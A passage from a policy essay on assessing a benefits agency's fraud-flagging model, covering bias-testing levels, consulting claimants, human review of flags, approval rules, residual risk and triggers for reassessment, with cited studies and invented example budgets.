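|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | The one or two most at risk | Each main characteristic, such as age, sex and disability | Also types of disability, and combinations such as age with sex | Also any group that claimants' organisations propose |
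| Gap in false-positive rates that stops the launch | No fixed limit | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| Valid claims per group needed to detect it | A quick count | 430 | 1,060 | 2,210 |
| Who tests | Staff | Staff, and a reviewer repeats the calculation | An outsider who runs the model | An outsider who also chooses the claims |
| Repeat on live claims | Yearly | Twice a year | Quarterly | Monthly |

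Testing combinations of characteristics can reveal problems that testing each one separately would miss. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) checked COMPAS for every combination of race, sex and age group. It found unusually high false-positive rates in nearly every group of defendants under 25, although the public debate had been about race. Testing more groups also produces more false alarms. If the agency tests 20 independent groups at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent gap even if the model is fair. It should either use a stricter significance level for each group, which requires larger samples, or repeat the test on new claims for any group that fails.

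A limit in percentage points on the gap between two groups' error rates is too lenient when errors are rare. Rates of 1% and 3% differ by only two points, but one group faces three times the risk of the other. For such systems, the rule-maker should also limit the ratio between the rates.

The burden of proof could also change with the level. In the usual test, the model passes unless the data show that it is unfair, so an agency with a tiny sample will nearly always pass. Singh and colleagues mention that an organisation testing its own model may prefer to reverse this and try to show that the model is fair. From Level III up, a rule-maker could require this reversal and let the agency launch only if the data show that the gap is below the limit. An agency with too few claims from people with a rare condition could not show this, so it would have to pay their flagged claims on time and check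 them afterwards until it had enough data.

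## Consulting the people affected

An agency can test only for harms and groups it has already thought of. The flagging model treats a recent change of bank account as suspicious, but a claimant who has just left a violent partner may have changed accounts to protect her money from him or her. She may also badly need that month's payment. A comparison of error rates would miss this problem because the agency doesn't record who has left a violent partner. Someone who works at a women's shelter could easily point it out.

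Claimants can also say whether the agency should use the model at all. The tests are based on the assumption that it will. One claimant might prefer random checks, because being picked at random implies nothing about her honesty. Another might want the agency to pay claims first and check them later.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, describes a tool that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina (*Algorithmic impact assessment*, 2022). When clinics in Thailand used it, poor lighting and unreliable internet connections caused delays. In the original study, by Emma Beede and colleagues (2020), the tool rejected about a fifth of 1,838 images. The fallback was to refer the patient to a hospital, but clinicians told the researchers that patients might struggle to travel that far.

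The second tool, Sepsis Watch, warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers worked closely with nurses on when the alarm should go off. The hospital adopted it successfully, but nobody foresaw that some clinicians would become go-betweens for the tool and their colleagues. The researchers mainly talked to staff in both cases, so the cases are weaker evidence for consulting patients or claimants.

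### From informing people to letting them stop a project

"Consultation" can give people very different amounts of power. The weakest form is informing them, which gives them no say in decisions but is necessary for every other form, because people can hardly object to a system they have never heard of. Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi, a system that estimates the risk of reoffending, since 2009. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, report that the authorities kept it "under the radar" and didn't tell prisoners how it assessed them or what the consequences could be.

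In consultation in the strict sense, the agency asks for views and then decides alone. Amsterdam did this with its welfare model, Smart Check. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Eileen Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a council of benefit recipients and advocates objected to the project, but the city went ahead with its pilot.

In co-design, the people affected make some of the decisions. For *WeBuildAI*, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff helped build models of how they would allocate donations, and the models then voted on each donation. The researchers report that this improved the distribution of food and made the procedure fairer. But everyone involved wanted to get food to people who needed it, whereas a benefits agency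 shares fewer goals with claimants it suspects of overclaiming.

The people affected by a project rarely have the power to stop it, but employment law can give it to them. Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that monitors staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

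### Tying the depth of engagement to the risk

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method, lets the results of its initial risk analysis guide how far people take part. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides engagement into five steps:

1. Identify the groups that the system may affect, especially people who are most at risk, most vulnerable or least able to influence the design.
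2. Consider what the team's own background might keep it from noticing. (A benefits team in which nobody has ever lived on benefits should realise this here.)
3. Set objectives for the engagement.
4. Choose a method that suits the people concerned, including those who are isolated or not online.
5. Carry it out and document it.

Under the Council of Europe's adopted guidance, a team may decide whether to engage anyone, and affected people contribute to the mitigation plan only "if and as appropriate". An earlier confidential draft by the Council's secretariat, which the civil liberties group Statewatch put online, required engagement in proportion to the risk and expected it to support the joint design of a mitigation plan. When the Council published the guidance in April 2026, its detailed advice on methods was still to come.

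Tying engagement to assessed risk is also somewhat circular. If the agency's staff overlook the claimant who left a violent partner, they will rate the risk lower and use that rating to justify consulting fewer people, and those left out might have mentioned her. HUDERIA lets teams change the order of its steps, so a team could talk to people first. A safer rule would require one short conversation with an outside organisation before the agency sets the level of any system. For the mail sorter, a phone call to a disability charity would be enough.

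Under the European Law Institute's model rules, the public can comment on a high-risk system after independent experts have reviewed its assessment. The authority publishes the assessment and the experts' report, leaving out any secrets, and gives people at least 30 days to comment online. It must make sure that those specifically affected can take part, and it may hold a hearing. The authority still makes the decision itself, but it must consider the comments and publish a reasoned final opinion with at least a summary of what people said.

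This order has an advantage, because a small disability organisation that can't afford a statistician can read what the experts found. But the experts need a working system to examine, so by the time the public comments, the authority has probably spent most of the money. The rules provide for "early and effective" participation, yet the only earlier step, which the authority may skip, is to consult representatives of the public on what the assessment should cover.

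The EU AI Act's recitals say that organisations preparing a fundamental rights impact assessment could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate. Russo Botero and Scott point out that Article 27 requires little beyond submitting a completed template. They want organisations to address the concerns people raise, give reasons for their decisions and always keep open the option of halting the project. They also want extra funding for participation. They worked with a Spanish consumer federation and a coalition of 17 organisations, some of which might receive such funding, but their description of Article 27 is accurate.

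### What consultation is worth in Canada

Only 10 of the 77 mitigation points in Canada's questionnaire are for consultation. A department needs 62 points to pass the 80% mark and can earn 67 from the other measures, so it can pass without consulting anyone.

The ten points for consultation can affect the outcome only if the other measures earn between 52 and 61. A department with fewer than 52 cannot reach the passing score of 62 even with full marks for consultation. If the other measures earn 62 or more, the department has already passed, so talking to its clients gains it nothing in the scoring.

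The questions themselves are good. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2025 text, the department names the groups it consulted and the stage of the project, from concept to decommissioning. It states separately whether it consulted the clients the system will affect most and those it will affect adversely, and it has to explain a "no" to either. It also lists significant concerns people raised and describes how it dealt with the feedback. However, the Government of Canada counts only four consultation questions towards the score. These are probably the four yes-or-no questions about whom the department consulted. If so, a department loses no points for ignoring the feedback.

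Consulting colleagues can also earn points. Employment and Social Development Canada earned one point on an older form for consulting its own lawyers, privacy office and other internal teams about its Machine Learning Workload project. It consulted nobody outside the federal government. The model marks some employment insurance files for closing without a recalculation, but an officer does the recalculation if the client enquires. A group representing unemployed people might have objected that few claimants will enquire about a recalculation they don't know is pending. It might also have disputed the department's answer that these clients were not particularly vulnerable.

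A rule-maker could fix the incentive by giving the 15% deduction only to departments that have consulted affected clients. It could also add a row for consultation to the schedule of duties, since neither Canada's 2023 schedule nor the 2024 proposal had one.

### The NHS trial

Developers have a stronger incentive to consult the people affected if they can't get something they need without doing so. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the NHS AI Lab, a programme for AI in English healthcare, designed an impact assessment that companies and researchers must complete to get medical images from a planned national platform. A team first discusses what its system could do to people and then takes part in a workshop with patients and clinicians. The patients can't refuse access themselves, but a data access committee considers the completed assessment, which is also made public, and can turn the team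 down.

The process relies on the NHS having data that developers want. The institute's user guide, *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), suggests that other organisations could adapt the exercises but would need another way to hold developers to account. For the benefits agency, the finance ministry could withhold the project's money until claimants had given their views.

According to the NHS Transformation Directorate's *Governing the use of data for AI*, the trial covered national imaging collections such as the Covid-19 chest imaging database. No findings from the trial seem to be public. The University of Edinburgh's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* summarises a 2024 review of the whole £170 million programme. It reports savings and health benefits from some technologies but doesn't mention the impact assessments. The NHS work is a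 useful model for designing a consultation, but it doesn't yet show whether the workshops changed any system or prevented harm to any patient.

### A plan for the flagging model

The flagging model is at Level II, but losing one mitigation point would raise it to Level III. The agency should plan for Level III, because if the level rises shortly before launch, it will be too late to consult anyone about the design. The figures below are invented.

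| | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 12, at least half of whom have had a payment held back for a check | 24, including people from each group that the bias tests will compare |
| Organisations | A disability charity and a welfare advice centre | Also a women's shelter and a group for people with fluctuating conditions |
| When | One session, before the agency signs the supplier's contract | Also a session on the prototype, and one after the peer review but before launch |
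| What they can influence | Whether to go ahead, which facts the model uses, the letter to claimants, help with hardship | Also the groups and error limits in the tests |
| Payment to each claimant | $100 per two-hour session, plus $50 for travel or care | The same |
| Payment to each organisation | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| Outside facilitator | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Total cost | $5,800 | $28,800 |

Even the Level III plan costs about an eighth of the $230,000 test of false-positive rates.

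The agency should randomly select claimants whose payments it has held back, invite them by letter and by phone, and let them join from home. The facilitator shouldn't tell the agency who said what, because claimants might not criticise an office that is about to decide their claim. The payment for taking part must not count as income. Otherwise the agency could reduce a claimant's benefit because she took part, or the model could flag her for undeclared earnings.

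The agency then records each concern with its reply, the reason and the name of the official responsible. For example, it might stop using changes of bank account after hearing from the shelter. It might reject the request to pay first and check later, and give its estimate of the money it would fail to recover. The agency should show participants this record before publishing it, so they can correct any errors. At Level III, an official outside the programme should answer any objection to using the model at all.

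### How consultation fails

If the agency has already signed the contract, claimants can influence the wording of a letter but little else. A rule-maker can prevent this by requiring the agency to hold the first consultation session before it signs, which is easy to check.

Participants may also be unlike the people the system will hurt. Those who answer an online invitation tend to have an internet connection and energy to spare, while the sickest claimants may have neither. Small groups also miss rare problems, even if the agency picks the members at random. If a problem affects 10% of claimants, a group of 12 has a 72% chance of including someone who has it, and a group of 24 has a 92% chance. For a problem that affects 1%, the chances are only 11% and 21%. An advice centre that sees 500 claimants a year would almost certainly have come across it, so there is good reason to pay organisations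 as well as individuals. None of these groups can show how common a problem is, so the agency still needs its tests.

Agencies also often fail to tell participants what came of their input. Publishing a summary that says only that participants "raised a range of views" is nearly as bad. People who gave up an afternoon and never heard what happened are unlikely to take part again, and the agency loses the benefit of their experience.

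The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) suggests that some form of participation is better than none. I doubt this is true of a consultation that comes too late to change anything. Such a consultation takes up claimants' time, lets the agency say it consulted them, and in Canada may earn points towards a lower impact level.

The institute acknowledges that good participation takes time and money, and that it is unclear who should pay. Consultation also arguably burdens the wrong people, because it asks disabled claimants to describe painful experiences so that an agency can avoid a mistake it should perhaps have spotted itself. If every agency follows the same rule, the same few charities will get all the invitations. Delaying a model can hurt claimants too. If the model would wrongly flag fewer people than officers do now, each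 month of delay leaves some claimants with a wait they could have avoided.

These burdens are a good reason to scale consultation with the level and to read existing complaints and appeals first. Several agencies could also share one paid panel, as long as they replaced some of its members each year. The burdens are a weaker reason not to consult people about the flagging model, because 24 people would give up six hours each, whereas the model could cause 400 people a year to lose weeks of income.

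Giving the panel a veto is harder to justify. Twenty-four claimants don't represent all 40,000, and they could block a model that would help most of the others. A power to delay would be more reasonable. If most of the panel objected, the agency could not launch the model until a minister had published a reply.

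## Human review of decisions and approval for use

A claimants' panel can at most delay the flagging model. An official decides whether the agency may use the model, and an officer then decides each claim. Both are accountable for results that software helped to produce.

### What the rules ask of a reviewer

Canada's schedule allows a system to make decisions without human involvement at Levels I and II but requires a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. For Levels III and IV, the 2023 text also requires the department to build specific points of human intervention into the process. In 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that people review the system's output at these levels for accuracy and appropriateness.

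This rule does little to protect claimants from the flagging model, because a claimant's wait starts when the model flags the claim, before an officer makes the final decision. A better rule would require human review before the system's output first affects someone. An officer would then have to confirm each flag before the agency held back the payment.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't specify who must make the final decision. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and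 support.

Human oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but there are no fixed levels. Only remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, has a precise requirement for more oversight. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act describes the reviewer's job better than Canada's schedule does, but it is less clear about who decides. An EU agency might satisfy Article 14 with a supervisor who watches a dashboard while the model refuses claims. But Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect people, and adding a token reviewer doesn't lift that restriction. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines that say an organisation "cannot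 avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement".

Organisations can let automated tools make decisions without meaning to. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, looked at employers that use automated recruitment tools. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of them thought the tools only supported their decisions, when in practice the tools were making the decisions.

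### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) gave the first full statement of the problem. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggested to him that people can't. He also argued that the policies themselves do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe and let agencies and suppliers blame the reviewer when it fails.

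Later experiments mostly support him on the first point. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants of different races with simulated AI advice. Participants chose each group equally often when they had no advice or unbiased advice, but when the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the advice even though they thought it was poor.

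Training doesn't reliably stop people from following wrong AI suggestions. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six cases with suggestions from a language model. For half of the doctors, the suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who got correct suggestions. Experience helps somewhat. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2023 study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated the mammogram correctly about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. When the suggestion was correct, both groups were right about 80% of the time.

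The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment with people who make such decisions for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose which applicant to hire or lend to in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had done timed arithmetic or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

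About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair model | No clear preference | Bias remained |
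| Generic model | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one, despite the warning. But they followed neither very closely, choosing the applicant a model clearly favored only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that these reviewers distrusted the AI and overrode it partly to suit their own preferences.

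This seems to contradict Wilson's result, where people followed the AI too much, but neither group could tell good advice from bad. A reviewer who can't do that is not a safeguard, even if they often disagree with the AI. Choosing between two short profiles is much simpler than making a real hiring decision, so the exact percentages may not apply in a benefits office.

There is less research on final decisions in real workplaces. Mesut Kaya, Toine Bogers and other researchers noted in March 2026 that few studies had compared the fairness of decisions by humans, by AI and by the two together. One encouraging study, by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), examined a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. They had heard the calls and could look up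 the families' records, so they had information that the scores left out.

HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, likewise found in a case study of lending that ambiguous cases require human judgement. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) helps to reconcile these findings. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the human was the better judge and to worsen them when the AI was.

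An officer should therefore be most useful where she can get information the flagging model doesn't have, such as whether an employer mistyped a figure, but checking this takes time.

### Three minutes or thirty

The new version of the flagging model from the bias test flags 5,050 of the 40,000 claims a year. Suppose an officer has to confirm each flag before the agency holds back the payment, and each confirmed flag leads to the usual four-hour check.

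| | 3 minutes per flag | 30 minutes per flag |
|---|---|---|
| Officer hours a year | 252.5 | 2,525 |
| Full-time officers, at 1,500 hours each | 0.17 | 1.7 |
| Cost at $60 an hour | $15,150 | $151,500 |

In three minutes, an officer can open the file, read the reason on the screen, see that the two earnings figures differ and click "confirm". She has then checked that the model read the records correctly, which it nearly always does, but she hasn't found out which figure is right. In thirty minutes, she can also read the claimant's letters, look for a payslip, phone the employer or the claimant, and write down the reasons for her decision.

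Managers will be tempted by the cheaper version of human review. *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) reports that Green told the Financial Times overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

The longer review takes about 2,270 more hours a year than the shorter one, but it could make up that time because each valid claim that an officer clears saves a four-hour check. The agency breaks even if the longer review clears about 570 more valid claims than the shorter one, which is a quarter of the 2,250 valid claims that the model flags.

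If the longer review clears half of the valid claims, it saves $270,000 in checks and costs $151,500, a gain of $118,500. But each invalid claim that an officer clears by mistake loses $3,000 and saves only the $240 cost of a check, so about 43 such mistakes among the 2,800 invalid claims would cancel the gain. The stronger reason for the longer review is that 1,125 people with valid claims would get their money on time.

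### Conditions for a real review

In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) suggests looking at a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A rule-maker has to turn these into criteria an inspector can check.

Time is the easiest part of human review to regulate. The schedule can set a minimum average time per file and require the agency to keep the software's record of how long each file was open. An average of 40 seconds would show that reviewers aren't reading the files, though a longer average wouldn't prove that they are.

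The officer also needs to see the original documents and have a way to contact the claimant. More detail about the model may not help, since people in the apartment-price experiments missed more of a model's mistakes when they could see its weights. She should probably judge the file before she sees the model's reason for flagging it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs of this kind made people rely less on wrong advice, although people liked them less. The agency could also mix some unflagged claims into her queue so that she can't assume every file is suspicious.

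Officers need more than the technical means to overrule the system. According to the EDPS, operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. An officer will hear from her manager if she clears a claim that later proves invalid, but she may never learn that she held up a valid one. The agency should count both mistakes in the same report and discipline nobody for a reasonable decision that turned out wrong. It should also explain when to override, because the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for such guidance. In interviews, they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, so managers shouldn't expect officers to resist a target for money saved.

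Overruling an AI suggestion should not be more work than accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they found. Many agencies create the same incentive to agree by asking officers to explain an override but not an agreement. Officers should write a one-sentence explanation whether they agree or override.

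The agency should then track how often officers override the model. The right rate depends on how often the model is wrong. About 45% of the new version's flags are on valid claims, so a perfect reviewer would override about 45% of flags, and a larger share in Group B than in Group A. If officers override only 3%, nearly 2,100 people with valid claims still face a wait, even if every override is correct.

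A high override rate doesn't prove that the review works. An officer who overrode 45% of flags at random would match the perfect reviewer's rate and clear about 1,250 invalid claims. Overrides can also be biased. Alex Albright (2019) found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a recommendation of lenient bail terms for black defendants than for similar white defendants. The agency should therefore compare override rates between groups of claimants and between officers.

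Only cases with known answers show whether reviewers are right. Airport security tests its screeners this way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of ordinary bags. The agency could take old claims that officers have fully checked, change the names and slip one into each officer's queue every week. With 50 cases a year, an officer who makes the right call on 70% has a true rate of roughly 57% to 83%. That range is narrow enough to spot someone who simply agrees with the model, but too wide to rank good officers. At thirty minutes each, the cases would take each officer 25 hours a year.

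In a policy brief on the draft AI Act, Walter (2023) argued that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse. The benefits agency therefore shouldn't count "an officer reviews every flag" as a safeguard until officers have passed such a test.

### Who approves the system

The officers should be tested before launch, so that whoever approves the system can see the result. Green proposed a similar but larger-scale process called institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the algorithm. Green wanted this process to replace the individual reviewer as the main safeguard.

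Canada's approvals are less public, and the approver's seniority rises with the system's impact level. The deputy head approves systems at Level III, and the Treasury Board approves those at Level IV. A more senior approver is further from the programme and its targets and can refuse more easily, but she also knows less about the programme and has less time. Like the officer with three minutes per file, she gets a recommendation that is easiest to accept, and it comes from people who want her to accept it.

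She needs a short file that lets her disagree. For the flagging model, it should contain:

- both versions of the questionnaire, with a reason for every answer that changed
- the peer review and the agency's response, unedited
- the number of people the model would wrongly delay each year, next to the number that officers wrongly delay now
- the officers' results on the test cases, and proof that the budget covers thirty minutes per flag
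- the claimants' objections and the agency's replies
- a page by someone outside the programme on why the agency should not launch

The last item takes almost no effort to provide and is the one a project team is least likely to offer. The approver should also be able to give limited or conditional approval, such as allowing the model in one regional office, or only if the agency pays flagged claims on time. She shouldn't be able to drop the human review itself, which a US agency can do with a waiver.

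An approver's signature matters more if she can face consequences for it. Under the 2023 text of the Government of Canada's directive, the consequences of a breach can include any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Treasury Board considers appropriate. The 2024 proposal left that section out, although general rules on compliance would presumably still apply. Publishing the approver's name and reasons would put milder, but probably more regular, pressure on her.

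### The temptation to score low

A strict approval rule gives a team a reason to avoid the level that triggers it. A team at Level III has to brief the deputy head and may wait months for an answer, and at Level IV it has to persuade a committee of ministers. Nobody seems to have measured how often teams adjust their questionnaire answers to avoid a higher level. A published form wouldn't reveal it, because readers can't tell whether a team chose an answer out of caution or convenience.

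The 2024 proposal to require an assistant deputy minister's approval at Levels I and II would reduce the temptation only slightly, because that official's own programme usually needs the system.

A stronger safeguard would be to make any project that scores within five percentage points below a boundary get the approval needed for the level above. The flagging model, at 46.3% after its deduction, would then go to the deputy head for approval even though it is at Level II. A team could still aim for 44% to avoid this, but it would have to change several answers instead of one, which a reviewer is more likely to notice.

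The rule-maker can also make an honest high score less of a burden by limiting the wait for a decision. If the deputy head had to decide within 30 days of receiving a complete file, a team that scored itself at Level III would lose a month, and some teams would accept that delay rather than submit a questionnaire they couldn't defend. However, a missed deadline must not count as approval, or the riskiest systems could go into use without anyone having read the file.

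## Residual risk, monitoring and reassessment

The official who approves the flagging model also accepts the harm that its safeguards will not prevent. Before launch, the agency has only its own estimate of this residual risk.

### Should safeguards lower the level?

A scheme can ignore safeguards when it sets the level, give limited credit for them, or recalculate the risk as if they all worked. The table applies each approach to the flagging model, which scored 92 risk points and 62 mitigation points on Canada's questionnaire.

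| Approach | Level | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | III | Claimants keep their protections if a safeguard fails | The agency gains nothing from a safer design |
| Limited discount, as in Canada (15% off for departments with 80% of the mitigation points) | II | It rewards effort but can't lower the level by more than one | A single point can decide the level |
| Full recalculation, with each mitigation point cancelling a risk point | I | Duties match the remaining risk, if the estimate is right | Nobody outside the agency has to check the estimate |

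Under the EU AI Act, mitigation has almost no effect on how a system is classified. The flagging model stays in Annex III no matter how well its provider tests it or how carefully an officer reads each flag.

The Catalan model recalculates the risk in full, but it doesn't use the result to remove duties. As Rijo describes the software, the assessor rates each affected right, adds mitigation measures and then calculates the residual risk. Suppose the agency sets up an emergency payment that reaches flagged claimants within three days. The interference with their right to social security might then be "significant" instead of "serious", which would lower the overall impact from high to medium. If medium is still too high, the agency adds another measure and rates the right again.

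The Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa combines a fundamental rights impact assessment with the data protection impact assessment that data protection law requires. For data security, it has separate entries for impact and probability before and after controls, so a reader can see how much a low result depends on the controls and ask for evidence that they work. These entries also make it easier to notice when an organisation counts a safeguard twice, first to lower the initial rating and again to lower the rating after controls.

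Basing duties on the risk recalculated after mitigation would be circular. If the agency assigned officers to read every flag, the risk rating would fall, and the duty to have them do so would no longer apply. If the agency then moved the officers to other work, the risk would return.

There is still a good case for giving some credit for mitigation. Without it, an agency that pays flagged claims on time and checks them afterwards has the same duties as one that leaves claimants without rent money. The Level III duties in the invented budget cost $150,000 a year, which could fund many emergency payments. A team that can't lower its level by improving the system also has more reason to slant its assessment answers.

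Mitigation should lower the assessed risk mainly when it changes what the system can do. If the software can't withhold a payment, claimants are protected even when officers are overworked, whereas a training course protects them only as long as someone keeps running it. Outside review, bias tests, monitoring and other duties that show whether safeguards work should be based on the level of risk before mitigation.

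### Promises that replace a study

American environmental law has long allowed this kind of credit. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, a federal agency that is unsure about a project's effects first does a short environmental assessment. If the effects could be significant, it must prepare a full environmental impact statement, which can take years. Otherwise it issues a finding of no significant impact and goes ahead. The agency can also issue a "mitigated" finding, in which it promises measures that reduce otherwise significant effects to below that threshold. For example, it might promise to create a wetland to replace one that a road will destroy.

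The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen (2002) saw some value in these findings, because agencies that want to avoid the full study have a reason to improve their projects early. But agencies seldom checked whether the measures had worked.

Wetlands are a good test of such promises because anyone can visit the sites. Stephen Brown and Peter Veneman (2001) checked 114 wetland replacement projects in Massachusetts and found that more than half broke the state's rules. In about a fifth, nobody had tried to build the wetland. Developers had made these promises to get state permits, so the study doesn't measure mitigated findings directly. The incentive is similar, though, since the developer already has permission by the time the work is due.

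In 2011 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality advised agencies to promise only mitigation measures they had the authority and money to carry out, and to monitor the results. Its 2024 rules required monitoring plans for measures that agencies relied on to find that a project would have no significant impact, but in 2025 it withdrew all its regulations under the National Environmental Policy Act.

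Canada's scheme has a similar gap, because a project's level can change only through a new assessment. If the agency stops logging overrides three months after launch, it no longer deserves the points for the log, but the model stays at Level II until someone redoes the assessment. A rule-maker could close the gap by making every credited measure a condition of approval. The published assessment would name the person responsible for each measure and the evidence they must keep, and the model would return to Level III on the day a measure needed for Level II lapsed.

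### When the remaining risk is acceptable

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the residual risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable", both for each hazard and overall, but does not define how much risk is acceptable. A European standard on AI risk management may eventually help. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from Europe's trade union confederation, reported in February that a draft had gone to the European Commission but not yet to public enquiry. The draft covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and these two fields have different traditions for deciding how much risk is too much.

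In British safety law, employers must make many risks "as low as reasonably practicable". The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned a miner who died when an unsupported part of a roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A precaution that costs somewhat more than the expected harm is therefore still required. Britain's safety regulator also generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, whatever it would cost to reduce.

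Suppose the benefits agency withholds payments based on a flag alone, and 400 of its 500 flags a year are wrong. Having an officer first spend thirty minutes reviewing each flag would cost $15,000. If the officers clear half of the wrong flags, the agency avoids 200 checks at $240 each and saves $33,000 overall, so it has no good reason not to do this. It could also pay the remaining flagged claims on time and check them afterwards. If it then failed to recover $100,000 in overpayments, sparing the 200 people still wrongly flagged a wait would cost $500 each, which isn't grossly disproportionate to three weeks without income. But a $2 million records system that would spare ten people a year for five years would cost $40,000 per person, and the agency could reasonably refuse to buy it.

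This test compares harm with money, on the assumption that the agency may impose the harm if avoiding it costs enough. The legal test of proportionality starts from the person's right and sets three conditions for limiting it. Mougan and colleagues apply the same conditions to the burden of testing a model, but here the burden is on the claimant. Holding back her payment must help to find overpayments, there must be no milder method that would work equally well, and the harm to her must not outweigh the benefit. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also forbids any limit that takes away the essence of a right.

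A benefit to many people doesn't automatically satisfy the last condition. In *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a police DNA database helped to solve crimes, and still found it disproportionate to indefinitely keep the profiles of people suspected of a crime but never convicted. One applicant had been arrested at eleven and later acquitted. If courts only added up gains and losses, saving enough taxpayers a few cents each could justify evicting an innocent claimant. Some rights, such as the right not to suffer degrading treatment, allow no balancing at all.

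The residual risk has to be acceptable for each right. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a method for EU-funded researchers, though the note isn't official EU guidance. Like the Catalan model, the method doesn't average ratings across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026).

The agency should first test whether the model is proportionate. If it isn't, the agency has to change or abandon it, however much it saves. If it is, the agency should keep adding safeguards until the next one would be grossly disproportionate. In his 2024 article, Mantelero also wants the assessor to ask again at the end whether an option without AI would be less risky. By then the agency knows how many people its safeguards will fail to protect, so it can give a better answer than at the start.

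### What should trigger a new assessment

The steps so far rely on predictions, which can prove wrong after launch. The Government of Canada's 2023 text required departments to review and update their assessments, and the current directive also requires approval. The government suggests aligning the reviews with the department's monitoring and reporting, and lets each department choose the interval.

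Canada requires these reviews on a schedule and after a change in a system's functions or scope. But a scheduled review can come too late, and a system can become more harmful even if its functions and scope stay the same. The agency therefore needs a longer list of triggers.

| Trigger | Example for the flagging model | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | A year has passed, or six months at Level III | Checks every answer against current evidence |
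| Changed function or scope | The agency wants to stop payments that people already receive | Completes a new assessment before the change |
| New population | The agency takes over benefits for injured veterans | Consults them and tests for bias before the model scores their claims |
| Update to the model or its data | The supplier retrains the model | Compares both versions on old claims |
| Complaints | Five people in a month report the same kind of mistake | Investigates within ten working days |
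| Override patterns | Officers override 10% of flags in one office and 50% in another | Finds out whether the claims or the officers differ |

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the system is working well, because claimants may not know that a model flagged them. If the override rate falls from 40% to 5%, the model may have improved or officers may have stopped reading the files, and the hidden test cases can show which.

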